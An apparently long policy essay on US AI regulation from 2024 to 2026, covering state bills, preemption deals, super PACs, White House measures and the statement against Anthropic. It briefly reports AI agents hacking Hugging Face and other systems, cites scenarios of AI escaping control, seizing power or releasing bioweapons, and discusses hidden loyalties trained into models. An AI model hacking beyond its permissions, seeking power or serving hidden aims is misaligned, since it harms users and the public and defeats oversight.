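California's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Many accelerationists objected most to liability, because they expected it to lead cautious lawyers to block open models. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make rules of this kind.

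Wiener made major concessions in the final months, dropping a proposed state agency, removing criminal penalties and removing most of the power to sue a careless developer before any harm had happened. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the main accelerationist opponents still opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Accelerationists had won without offering anything in return. But Newsom also asked a group of experts to propose something better. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill.

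### Preemption with nothing in return

Congress can preempt state law by setting a minimum standard that states may exceed, or by barring them from regulating a subject at all. Many accelerationists want it to bar states from regulating AI, because otherwise the strictest large state can end up making the rules for everyone.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote. The ban came with no federal safety standard, so doomers would have lost state regulation and gained nothing in return. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, supporters later cut the ban to five years and applied it only to states that wanted federal broadband money. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, joined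 the majority once the ban was clearly going to fail, so fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests.

Doomers were on the winning side, along with child safety groups, unions, Republican governors and state attorneys general, who all had laws they wanted to keep. The vote therefore shows that accelerationists couldn't get preemption without offering something in return, but it is much weaker evidence of support for frontier safety rules.

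House leaders considered trying again that autumn by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. A poll cited by the Center for AI Safety found that 57% of voters opposed the idea and 19% supported it, and more than 200 lawmakers asked congressional leaders to drop it. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom's experts recommended more openness from developers, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, largely on their report. Newsom signed it a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener left out most of what accelerationists had hated in SB 1047, including the power to punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts almost every startup.

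In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill stricter than California's SB 53. Sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, it forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| Bill | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Deadline for reporting incidents | Highest fine |
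|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Yes | 72 hours | 30% of the cost of the model's training compute |
| SB 53 (signed, 2025) | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million |
| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Yes | 72 hours | $30 million |
| RAISE as agreed in December 2025 | No | 72 hours | $3 million |

Doomers got the first American laws written for catastrophic risks from frontier models, and accelerationists got rid of the parts that could have stopped a release. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and OpenAI and Meta were mildly positive after Newsom signed it. It helped that the leading companies were already publishing safety plans of some kind and that the fines are tiny. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, so the laws probably work mostly by embarrassing companies that break their own promises.

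Accelerationists tolerated the laws but still opposed the people who wrote them. Leading the Future, the accelerationist super PAC, announced a campaign against Bores in November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign his bill.

### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to override state AI laws by executive order, after Congress had refused to do so by statute. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. It also called for a federal statute that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and government procurement.

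The order gave accelerationists a threat to hold over state legislators and gave doomers nothing. The threat had limited effect. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act within ten days of the order. The order also depended on winning in court, which takes time, and companies had to obey SB 53 from January 2026 in the meantime. Accelerationists still needed Congress to act, which would require at least some Democratic votes.

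### Preemption for a safety standard

The proposed trade is a federal law that would set one safety standard for frontier models and bar states from regulating some of the same issues. Accelerationists would get a single set of rules, and doomers would get safety requirements that apply nationwide, including in states with no AI laws. Dean Ball suggested a version in 2025 that would have put SB 53's requirements into federal law.

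In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht agreed with Ball about the trade but thought Ball's terms offered doomers too little. Doomers already had SB 53 and saw little danger of losing it, so they wouldn't upset their allies just to get it again. He suggested adding, at a minimum, fairly light testing before release or light regulation of the largest developers. Preemption would extend somewhat beyond frontier safety, to subjects where a patchwork of state laws would be especially burdensome. Doomers would also have to keep other groups' causes out of the bill.

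Leicht urges haste because he expects both camps to lose influence. As AI enters people's lives, voters worry about jobs and children, and politicians respond. Doomers may gain ground on accelerationists, but their argument will have less effect on what Congress does. He doubts that doomers can make up for this by joining bigger movements. If a child safety bill contains a clause on frontier models and is a few votes short, its sponsors can drop the clause, and parents' groups have little reason to risk the bill to save it.

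He also imagined Leading the Future calling congressional offices, mentioning its $100 million and listing safety groups to avoid. A deal would let both camps spend that money on something else. He thought even a failed attempt would be useful, because it would show accelerationists that safety groups don't oppose every kind of preemption.

The negotiations would have to start in private, because bargaining openly might make either camp look desperate, and safety groups that did so would annoy the unions and parents' groups that had helped them beat the moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz would never have to endorse the deal. It could object mildly in public and tell congressional offices that it wasn't fighting the bill. This approach is realistic about how bills pass, but it is an uncomfortable way to override state laws that most voters seem to want to keep.

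Congress has since produced two versions of the trade. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page House draft on 4 June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft also called for audits of the leading laboratories twice a year.

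In September, Cruz was working on a stronger bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text.

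| Proposal | What doomers would get | What accelerationists would get |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nothing | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws |
| Leicht's version of the trade | Light testing before release, or light regulation of the largest developers | Preemption on frontier safety and some other subjects |
| House draft, June 2026 | Duties on catastrophic risk, audits twice a year | Three-year ban on state laws about developing models |
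| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, government power to block releases | Preemption of state AI laws |

Accelerationists who refused to accept disclosure rules in exchange for preemption in 2025 would, under the Senate draft, have to make a larger concession, something close to the veto that Dario Amodei wants. Leicht doubted that frightening incidents would do much for frontier safety law, but the Hugging Face hack probably did help, which counts against that part of his argument. Still, the draft is unpublished and a long way from becoming law, so he may yet be right about what Congress passes.

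### Objections to the trade

Leicht's worry about allies soon came true. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. These groups have little to gain from a federal rule on catastrophic risk and could lose state laws they care about. The draft narrowed preemption to model development, which should have reassured some of them but evidently wasn't enough.

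Some doomers thought they were getting too little. A safety group told Roll Call that the June plan did not do enough to counter "dangers of advanced AI". A doomer should compare a federal standard with the laws states would otherwise pass over the next few years, which may be stricter than current ones. California enacted a law a year after a veto, and its legislators might well go further after the events of 2026.

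People will judge the length of the ban differently depending on how fast they expect AI to advance. A three-year ban that began in mid-2026 would run until mid-2029. If Nikola Jurkovic is right that superintelligence could arrive by early 2028, states would be shut out for the whole period that matters, and doomers would have to rely entirely on the federal half of the deal. Someone who expects AI to change society slowly would see three years as a short break. This difference could make a deal easier to reach, because doomers with short forecasts should be willing to accept a longer ban in exchange for a strong federal standard now, and accelerationists who expect to be in business in 2035 should want a long ban most.

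The ban on state laws is also easier to enforce than the safety standard it would be traded for. If a state breaks the ban, a company can ask a court to apply it. The standard needs testers, a budget and officials who want to use them. An administration that disliked the standard could leave the testing office half empty while companies still benefited from preemption. Congress could guard against this by making preemption lapse whenever the government fails to carry out the tests, but neither draft is known to do so.

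Accelerationists have the opposite fear, that preemption will expire after three years while the federal regulator remains forever. They could ask for both to expire together, but many doomers would be alarmed if the power to block dangerous models ended just as the models became more dangerous.

Leicht wanted a deal before the midterms, partly because he thought a partisan bill would fail in the Senate even if Democrats did well. The two parties will still need each other in 2027. Democrats will decide what comes to a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Accelerationists therefore remain well placed to block bills until January 2029. They are much less well placed to get preemption, which they can no longer hope to pass through a Republican Congress.

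### The super PACs

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched Public First later that year, hoping to raise $50 million.

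The rivals spent the most on the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was running. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries.

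Bores finished second, so Leading the Future kept him out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result was little better for Public First, which outspent its rival by nearly two to one on a candidate who lost. The race also undermines Leicht's assumption that the safety side would always have less money, although he was talking about the whole country, and Public First could hardly spend $15 million in every district.

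Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest late bet was $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle. Most of the Republicans that either side backed in close races lost.

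Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, so its overall record can make it look stronger than it is (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The crypto and AI industries' side had together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). About two-thirds of the two industries' money came from crypto, and it was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the results don't prove that AI money put voters off, but they do make the threatening phone call that Leicht imagined less frightening.

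Voters themselves complained mostly about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over them with helping Democrats win, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People who object to a data centre because of their electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence. That fits Leicht's prediction that public feeling about AI would grow without much helping either camp's main cause. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its donors could easily replenish its funds before 2028.

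### The June order and the secret framework

While Congress argued, the White House began testing frontier models without a new statute. Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer a new model for testing and give the government exclusive access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.

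In August, the administration agreed on the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish them, so the public would not know which models the framework covered or where the thresholds were. Smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

Doomers got government testing before release, which Leicht had thought they would have to accept preemption to get. Accelerationists avoided a licensing requirement, because the testing is voluntary. Neither camp had to concede anything to the other, but neither can rely on what it got, because companies can stop taking part and the president can quickly rewrite the order.

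### The White House accord

On 29 September, after the summer's agent hacks, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. They also said they would work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no penalties.

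Each camp could describe the accord as a success. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying what they might contain. That vagueness probably made it easier to sign, and it left the disagreement about law unresolved.

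Trump then created a task force on AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and is meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

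The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Musk's xAI) agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
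- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Doomers have wanted outside auditors for years, and a White House that calls AI takeover a hoax has now got six companies to promise to use them. But the companies write the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so an auditor could be in place by New Year's Eve and still have seen very little by the summer.

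### Would both camps rather have fixed rules?

The June order and the accord both leave much to the judgement of a few officials. In principle, this should give both accelerationists and doomers a reason to support a law with published rules instead.

Accelerationists have complained for years about officials and large companies making rules together in private, and the August framework closely resembles this. Startups can't plan for a threshold they aren't allowed to see. Powers that seem harmless under Trump will also pass to the next president, who may be much more eager to use them.

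Doomers have already seen how quickly an executive order can be undone. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The present arrangements depend on officials whose instructions include avoiding overregulation. If the tests are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government found something alarming and chose not to act.

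The argument is weaker for accelerationists with access to the White House, because they have less need for published rules. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes Andreessen and Horowitz describing a three-hour dinner with Trump in 2024, where they discussed his promise to repeal Biden's order. They had tried to meet Biden and failed. Techdirt, which is very hostile to both men, concludes that they cared more about access than about policy.

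Whether a company should prefer a fixed rule to officials' discretion depends on its chance of facing hostile officials. Suppose, using invented numbers, that friendly officials don't delay its new model, hostile officials delay it by ten weeks, and a fixed rule delays it by four. The company should prefer the fixed rule if its chance of facing hostile officials is above 40%. Andreessen Horowitz might put that chance far lower while Trump is president, and an investor who expects superintelligence by early 2028 needn't consider his successor. A small laboratory that no official has heard of might already put the chance above 40%.

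Doomers have their own reason to keep some discretion. A fixed rule goes out of date, as the 10^26 threshold did when Anthropic trained frontier models below it. They want testers who can stop a model for a danger nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law, but accelerationists think this would give the testers unlimited power to block models.

So the two camps could both support making officials follow a published procedure, even though they don't share a preference for fixed rules as such. A law could let government testers judge a model but require them to publish their criteria and, as with a well-drafted licence, meet a deadline and answer to a court. The Senate draft already includes the right to go to court. According to Stan, the senators were still arguing about who would run the tests. That may matter more than anything else in the bill, because the same power would look very different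 if the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department or a private auditor held it.

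## What have they signed together?

Doomers have organised several public statements about AI since 2023 and invited others to sign, but accelerationists have mostly stayed away. A statement is easier to agree on than a law, because nobody has to pay for it or enforce it, and few people lose an election over it. If the two groups couldn't agree on a few sentences, they would have little hope of agreeing on a federal bill.

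### Three statements without accelerationists

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed, along with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, none of whom had signed the pause letter two months earlier. It was easy for them to accept because it mentioned no policy, and a signer could favour anything from more research to a worldwide ban. But it treated extinction as a real possibility, which accelerationists found hard to accept, and no well-known accelerationist signed. Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* a week later.

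The Future of Life Institute went much further in October 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, as Hardin noted in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), a press release for the institute. Other early signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. None of these people campaigns for faster AI.

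Someone who expects superintelligence to be safe and popular could in theory accept a ban on those terms. But the institute set no deadline for scientists to reach a verdict, so an accelerationist would see a high chance of the ban becoming permanent. It is also unclear who would do the research to show that superintelligence was safe. If only a government laboratory could do it, the ban would create the kind of monopoly accelerationists fear.

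In March 2026 the institute helped assemble a wider group, which met in New Orleans to ratify *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to Hardin, it contains 33 principles under five themes, one of which is avoiding concentration of power. The more specific principles include no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. The declaration's site displays 42 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI, and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. None of the 42 is an accelerationist group.

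In the organisers' polling, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", making it the most popular principle. Andreessen could probably agree too, since he describes AI as a program that people own and control. He would be much less likely to accept criminal liability. Some endorsers also defined their movement in opposition to people like the founders of e/acc. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person", and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, looks forward to intelligence moving beyond biology.

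### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety published a different kind of statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In its three sentences, the signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that it "could concentrate power and escape human control". They say the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation" while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to oppose what they see as a reckless bid for power "in the name of the greater good".

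The signers name Anthropic as an opponent but ask for no law. Someone could act on the statement by refusing to buy the company's shares or work there, or by opposing its bills. An announcement from the Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), quotes a different ending, possibly from an earlier draft, in which the signers want to "curb Anthropic's political influence". That wording is slightly closer to a policy, but it still doesn't specify what a legislator should do.

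The site displays 92 names, many of them professors with no stake in the AI industry. The list includes three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the economist Oliver Hart, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and a former prime minister of Nepal. Nate Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and three leaders of PauseAI's branches represent the doomers. The accelerationist Verdon is also listed, with "Beff Jezos" in brackets after his name.

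George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, is close to Verdon's camp. Hotz and Verdon have both argued against slowing AI in public debates with Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who also signed. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, is an advocate of open weights. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so a grudge over the hack wouldn't explain why Wolf signed a statement against Anthropic.

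| Statement | Organiser | Main demand | Who signed | Any declared accelerationist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | AI researchers, heads of leading laboratories | No well-known one |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Scientists, celebrities, political figures from left and right | No well-known one |
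| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute and allies | 33 principles, including criminal liability for some executives | Unions, religious and family groups, progressives, doomers | No well-known one |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power | Academics, writers, doomers, open-source advocates | Yes, Verdon |

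The 2023 statement also left out policy, which evidently was not enough to attract accelerationists. In November the organisers also avoided asking anyone to agree that AI could kill everybody. The first sentence reports what Anthropic warns about without endorsing the warning. Someone who thinks the warning is nonsense can therefore sign, because a company that spreads a scare story to sell its product would also deserve criticism.

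Verdon's signature is still weak evidence of a wider agreement. Only about six of the 92 people are best known for opposing restrictions on AI or promoting open technology. David Sacks and Andreessen, who have far more influence over American law, are not on the displayed list. Some signers also run companies that could gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered. Igor Babuschkin co-founded the rival laboratory xAI and now runs another AI company, and Verdon's company develops AI hardware. By Andreessen's standard, they would be possible bootleggers, although commercial gain wouldn't explain why a mathematician at Oxford signed.

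*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) put the number above 1,000 five days later. Investors don't seem to have minded, as Anthropic began the day valued at $1.5 trillion and ended it at about $1.76 trillion.

### How strong are the charges?

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three charges against Anthropic from the Center for AI Safety: that the company warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

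Much of the evidence for the charge about self-improvement comes from Anthropic itself. The Future of Life Institute cites the company's share prospectus, which discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. Anthropic also expected it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. In an investor presentation that leaked in 2023, the company promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". METR's October 2026 assessment provided evidence that AI had nearly doubled the speed of the company's development.

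Tegmark thinks this shows that Anthropic has "two faces", one for the public and another for investors. That seems only partly right. A prospectus is public, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company told investors about both the danger and the advantage. The better complaint is that it keeps doing what it calls dangerous, although it has since slowed down a little.

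Anthropic did weaken its pledge. It argued that pausing alone would leave it behind other developers without reducing the overall risk much. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* replied that loosening commitments speeds up development, which gives companies another reason to loosen them. Both arguments could be true, since keeping a pledge can set one company back too far, while dropping it still makes the race worse. The word "quietly" in the statement is harder to defend, because the change made the news within days. Heidy Khlaaf, a critic quoted by the AI Now Institute, called it a "strategic announcement" that the company was open for business.

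The lobbying charge is the most disputed. Anthropic's defenders can say the company asked for changes to SB 1047 because the bill couldn't pass without them, but Newsom vetoed the weaker version anyway. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the proposal it adapted. He thought passing it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

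Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks, an accelerationist, called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture". Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strong, while the Center for AI Safety thinks it has made them too weak. The phrase "self-serving regulation" fits both complaints, so people who disagree about what Anthropic has done wrong can sign the same sentence.

### The signers' reasons and Anthropic's answer

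Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that comes to see its dominance as good for humanity. This concern helps explain the phrase "in the name of the greater good". Two months earlier, in *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) had argued that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get there. That argument makes Verdon an awkward co-signer, but a signer can object to Anthropic's power without objecting to a future that belongs to machines.

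Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, wants Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for "binding legislation" that would make its competitors stop too. More than 100 protesters, including Jacob Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Verdon rejects top-down direction on principle, so he would probably not support Aguirre's proposal.

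In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) made a more limited argument. He was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he thought a company that takes on that responsibility must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to force it to race. His example was a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

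Soares faults Amodei for not being alarming enough in public. A critic whom Fortune quoted alongside Sacks faulted Amodei for being too alarming, because public fear makes it harder to build data centres. Amodei can't satisfy both by changing what he says.

Anthropic's general defence is that it has tried to create a "race to the top on safety". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that a developer could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. That doesn't answer the three charges directly, though it might justify some of what Anthropic has done if rivals copied its precautions and wouldn't have taken them otherwise. But several leading companies, including Anthropic, have lately weakened their promises to pause, so they have become less cautious on at least one important measure.

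Critics of the statement can fairly object that it singles out one company. The organisers concede that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but say they chose Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Judging companies by whether they keep their promises is easiest on those that promise least. It seems fairer to say, as Mowshowitz did earlier, that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. Some people in AI safety would dispute that Anthropic is the best option. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

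The campaign could also discourage disclosure. Anthropic invited METR to study its research, and its opponents used the findings against it, so another company might let evaluators see less. But disclosure would be pointless if nobody could criticise a company for what it disclosed. A law requiring every leading company to publish the same information would solve much of this problem, because no company would suffer for being more open than its rivals.

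### Pinker signs and then attacks doomerism

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is the first signatory on the displayed list. On 23 November, five days after the statement appeared, he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long attack on predictions of AI doom. It starts with the passage in *AI 2027* where an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

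The essay continues an argument with Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, higher than the odds betting markets give Marco Rubio of becoming the next Republican presidential nominee. Pinker had already expressed doubts about such scenarios in a 2018 book. When Alexander challenged him this autumn to a public debate for money, Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth.

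Pinker's essay is consistent with his signature because he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Someone can think a company is careless or hypocritical without expecting it to kill everyone. But Soares signed the same text because he thinks companies like Anthropic may well kill everyone. If Congress asked them both what to do about Anthropic, they would probably give very different answers.

Fear of AI doesn't predict what people think of Anthropic either. Alexander fears extinction far more than Pinker does, yet he argues against worried researchers leaving the more careful companies. Khlaaf criticizes Anthropic's safety claims because she thinks the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary errors and misuse. If Anthropic accepted her criticism, it would have a reason to talk less about superintelligence, which doomers would hate.

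### The same fear of power, opposite remedies

The signers all seem to oppose a small group gaining power over everyone else through AI. Sacks's side has the same worry about Anthropic. The critic quoted by Fortune thought that in Amodei's "maximalist" vision, only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use extremely powerful AI.

Buterin explains how people who share this worry reach different conclusions. Some expect AI to be about as big as the Industrial Revolution, so their instinct is that all of humanity should share it, rather than let a few people in one country decide who gets it. Others think an AI able to destroy the world could be less than three years away, and their instinct is to ask why anyone is building it. Both groups can object to a company that wants to build powerful AI first because it considers itself the good guys.

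A simple model shows when each remedy makes sense. Suppose that

chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − a)^n × (1 − b/n)

- n is the number of developers with the most powerful AI.
- a is the chance that any one of them permanently loses control of it.
- b is the chance that a developer who had it alone would use it to seize lasting power. With more developers, each can resist the others, so this chance falls to b/n.

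The table sets b at 20%. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that each developer loses control (a) | One developer | Ten developers | A hundred developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 21% | 11% | 63% |
| 50% | 60% | over 99% | almost 100% |

If losing control is very unlikely, as many accelerationists think, the main danger is a monopoly, and spreading the technology removes most of that danger. If each developer has an even chance of losing control, more developers make things much worse. One developer is the least bad choice in the bottom row, but anyone who believed those odds would want no developers.

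The case for letting one careful company lead depends on other assumptions. Suppose a is 10%, but people trust the company so much that b is only 2%. The chance of disaster is then 12% with one developer and 65% with ten. Someone who thinks the technology will be built anyway might defend Anthropic in roughly this way. An accelerationist can reject the high value of a, a doomer can reject the claim that nobody can stop the race, and either can distrust the company. They can therefore oppose Anthropic together without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

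The model is too simple. It assumes every developer is equally careful and that their failures are unrelated, though in practice developers copy one another's methods. It also leaves out the defences people could build if good AI were widely available. Those defences would improve the figures for ten or a hundred developers, but only while some of the AI systems remained under control.

Doomers also disagree about who would end up with the power. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, a paper on losing control of AI, argues that advanced AI will increasingly "absorb power" instead of giving it to its owners. On this view, whoever builds superintelligence first won't control it for long, so sharing it among many owners doesn't spread power among people. An advocate of open weights would reply that this assumes the disputed point, that the systems are uncontrollable.

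The two sides come closer to agreeing that promises are weak protection. *Keep The Future Human*, which opposes building the most advanced AI, points out that safeguards that make a model refuse to help with bombs do nothing to stop concentration of power. A company could become overwhelmingly powerful while its model behaved as intended. Wolf's allies and Aguirre's could agree on that while disagreeing about whether the answer is more access to AI or less AI.

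### Which rules could satisfy both?

A ban on hidden loyalties could be useful to both camps because it would make it harder for a few people to gain power through AI, regardless of how many developers there should be. A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to serve a company, an official or a party without telling its users. Andreessen fears that AI will become the control layer for everything, so he has a strong reason to oppose hidden loyalties in it. Doomers already want better ways to find hidden aims in a model, and many of the same tests would apply whether a person put the aim there or it arose by accident. The ban would cause little delay. Its main weakness is that no existing test can reliably show that a model has no hidden loyalty.

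Competition law is less promising as common ground than it sounds. Regulators could stop a leading company from buying its rivals or signing exclusive contracts for most of the world's chips, which would benefit open-source developers and startups. But doomers may want fewer competitors at the most dangerous moment, so that the leader has less reason to rush. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead, an arrangement an accelerationist would call a cartel.

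A more ambitious policy would limit private leads by forbidding a company to use a powerful model in its own AI research for more than a short time unless qualified outsiders could use the model too. The company could comply by giving others access or by leaving the model idle. Advocates of open technology would get a smaller gap between the company and everyone else, and doomers would get a check on private recursive self-improvement.

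The company might release the model too early. Doomers would want safety tests before any wider access, and accelerationists would see the testers as new gatekeepers. Letting outside researchers use the model on the company's computers, without giving them the weights, would reduce the risk, but it would give open-source advocates much less than they want. Verdon would presumably also object to a government deciding how a company may use its own model.

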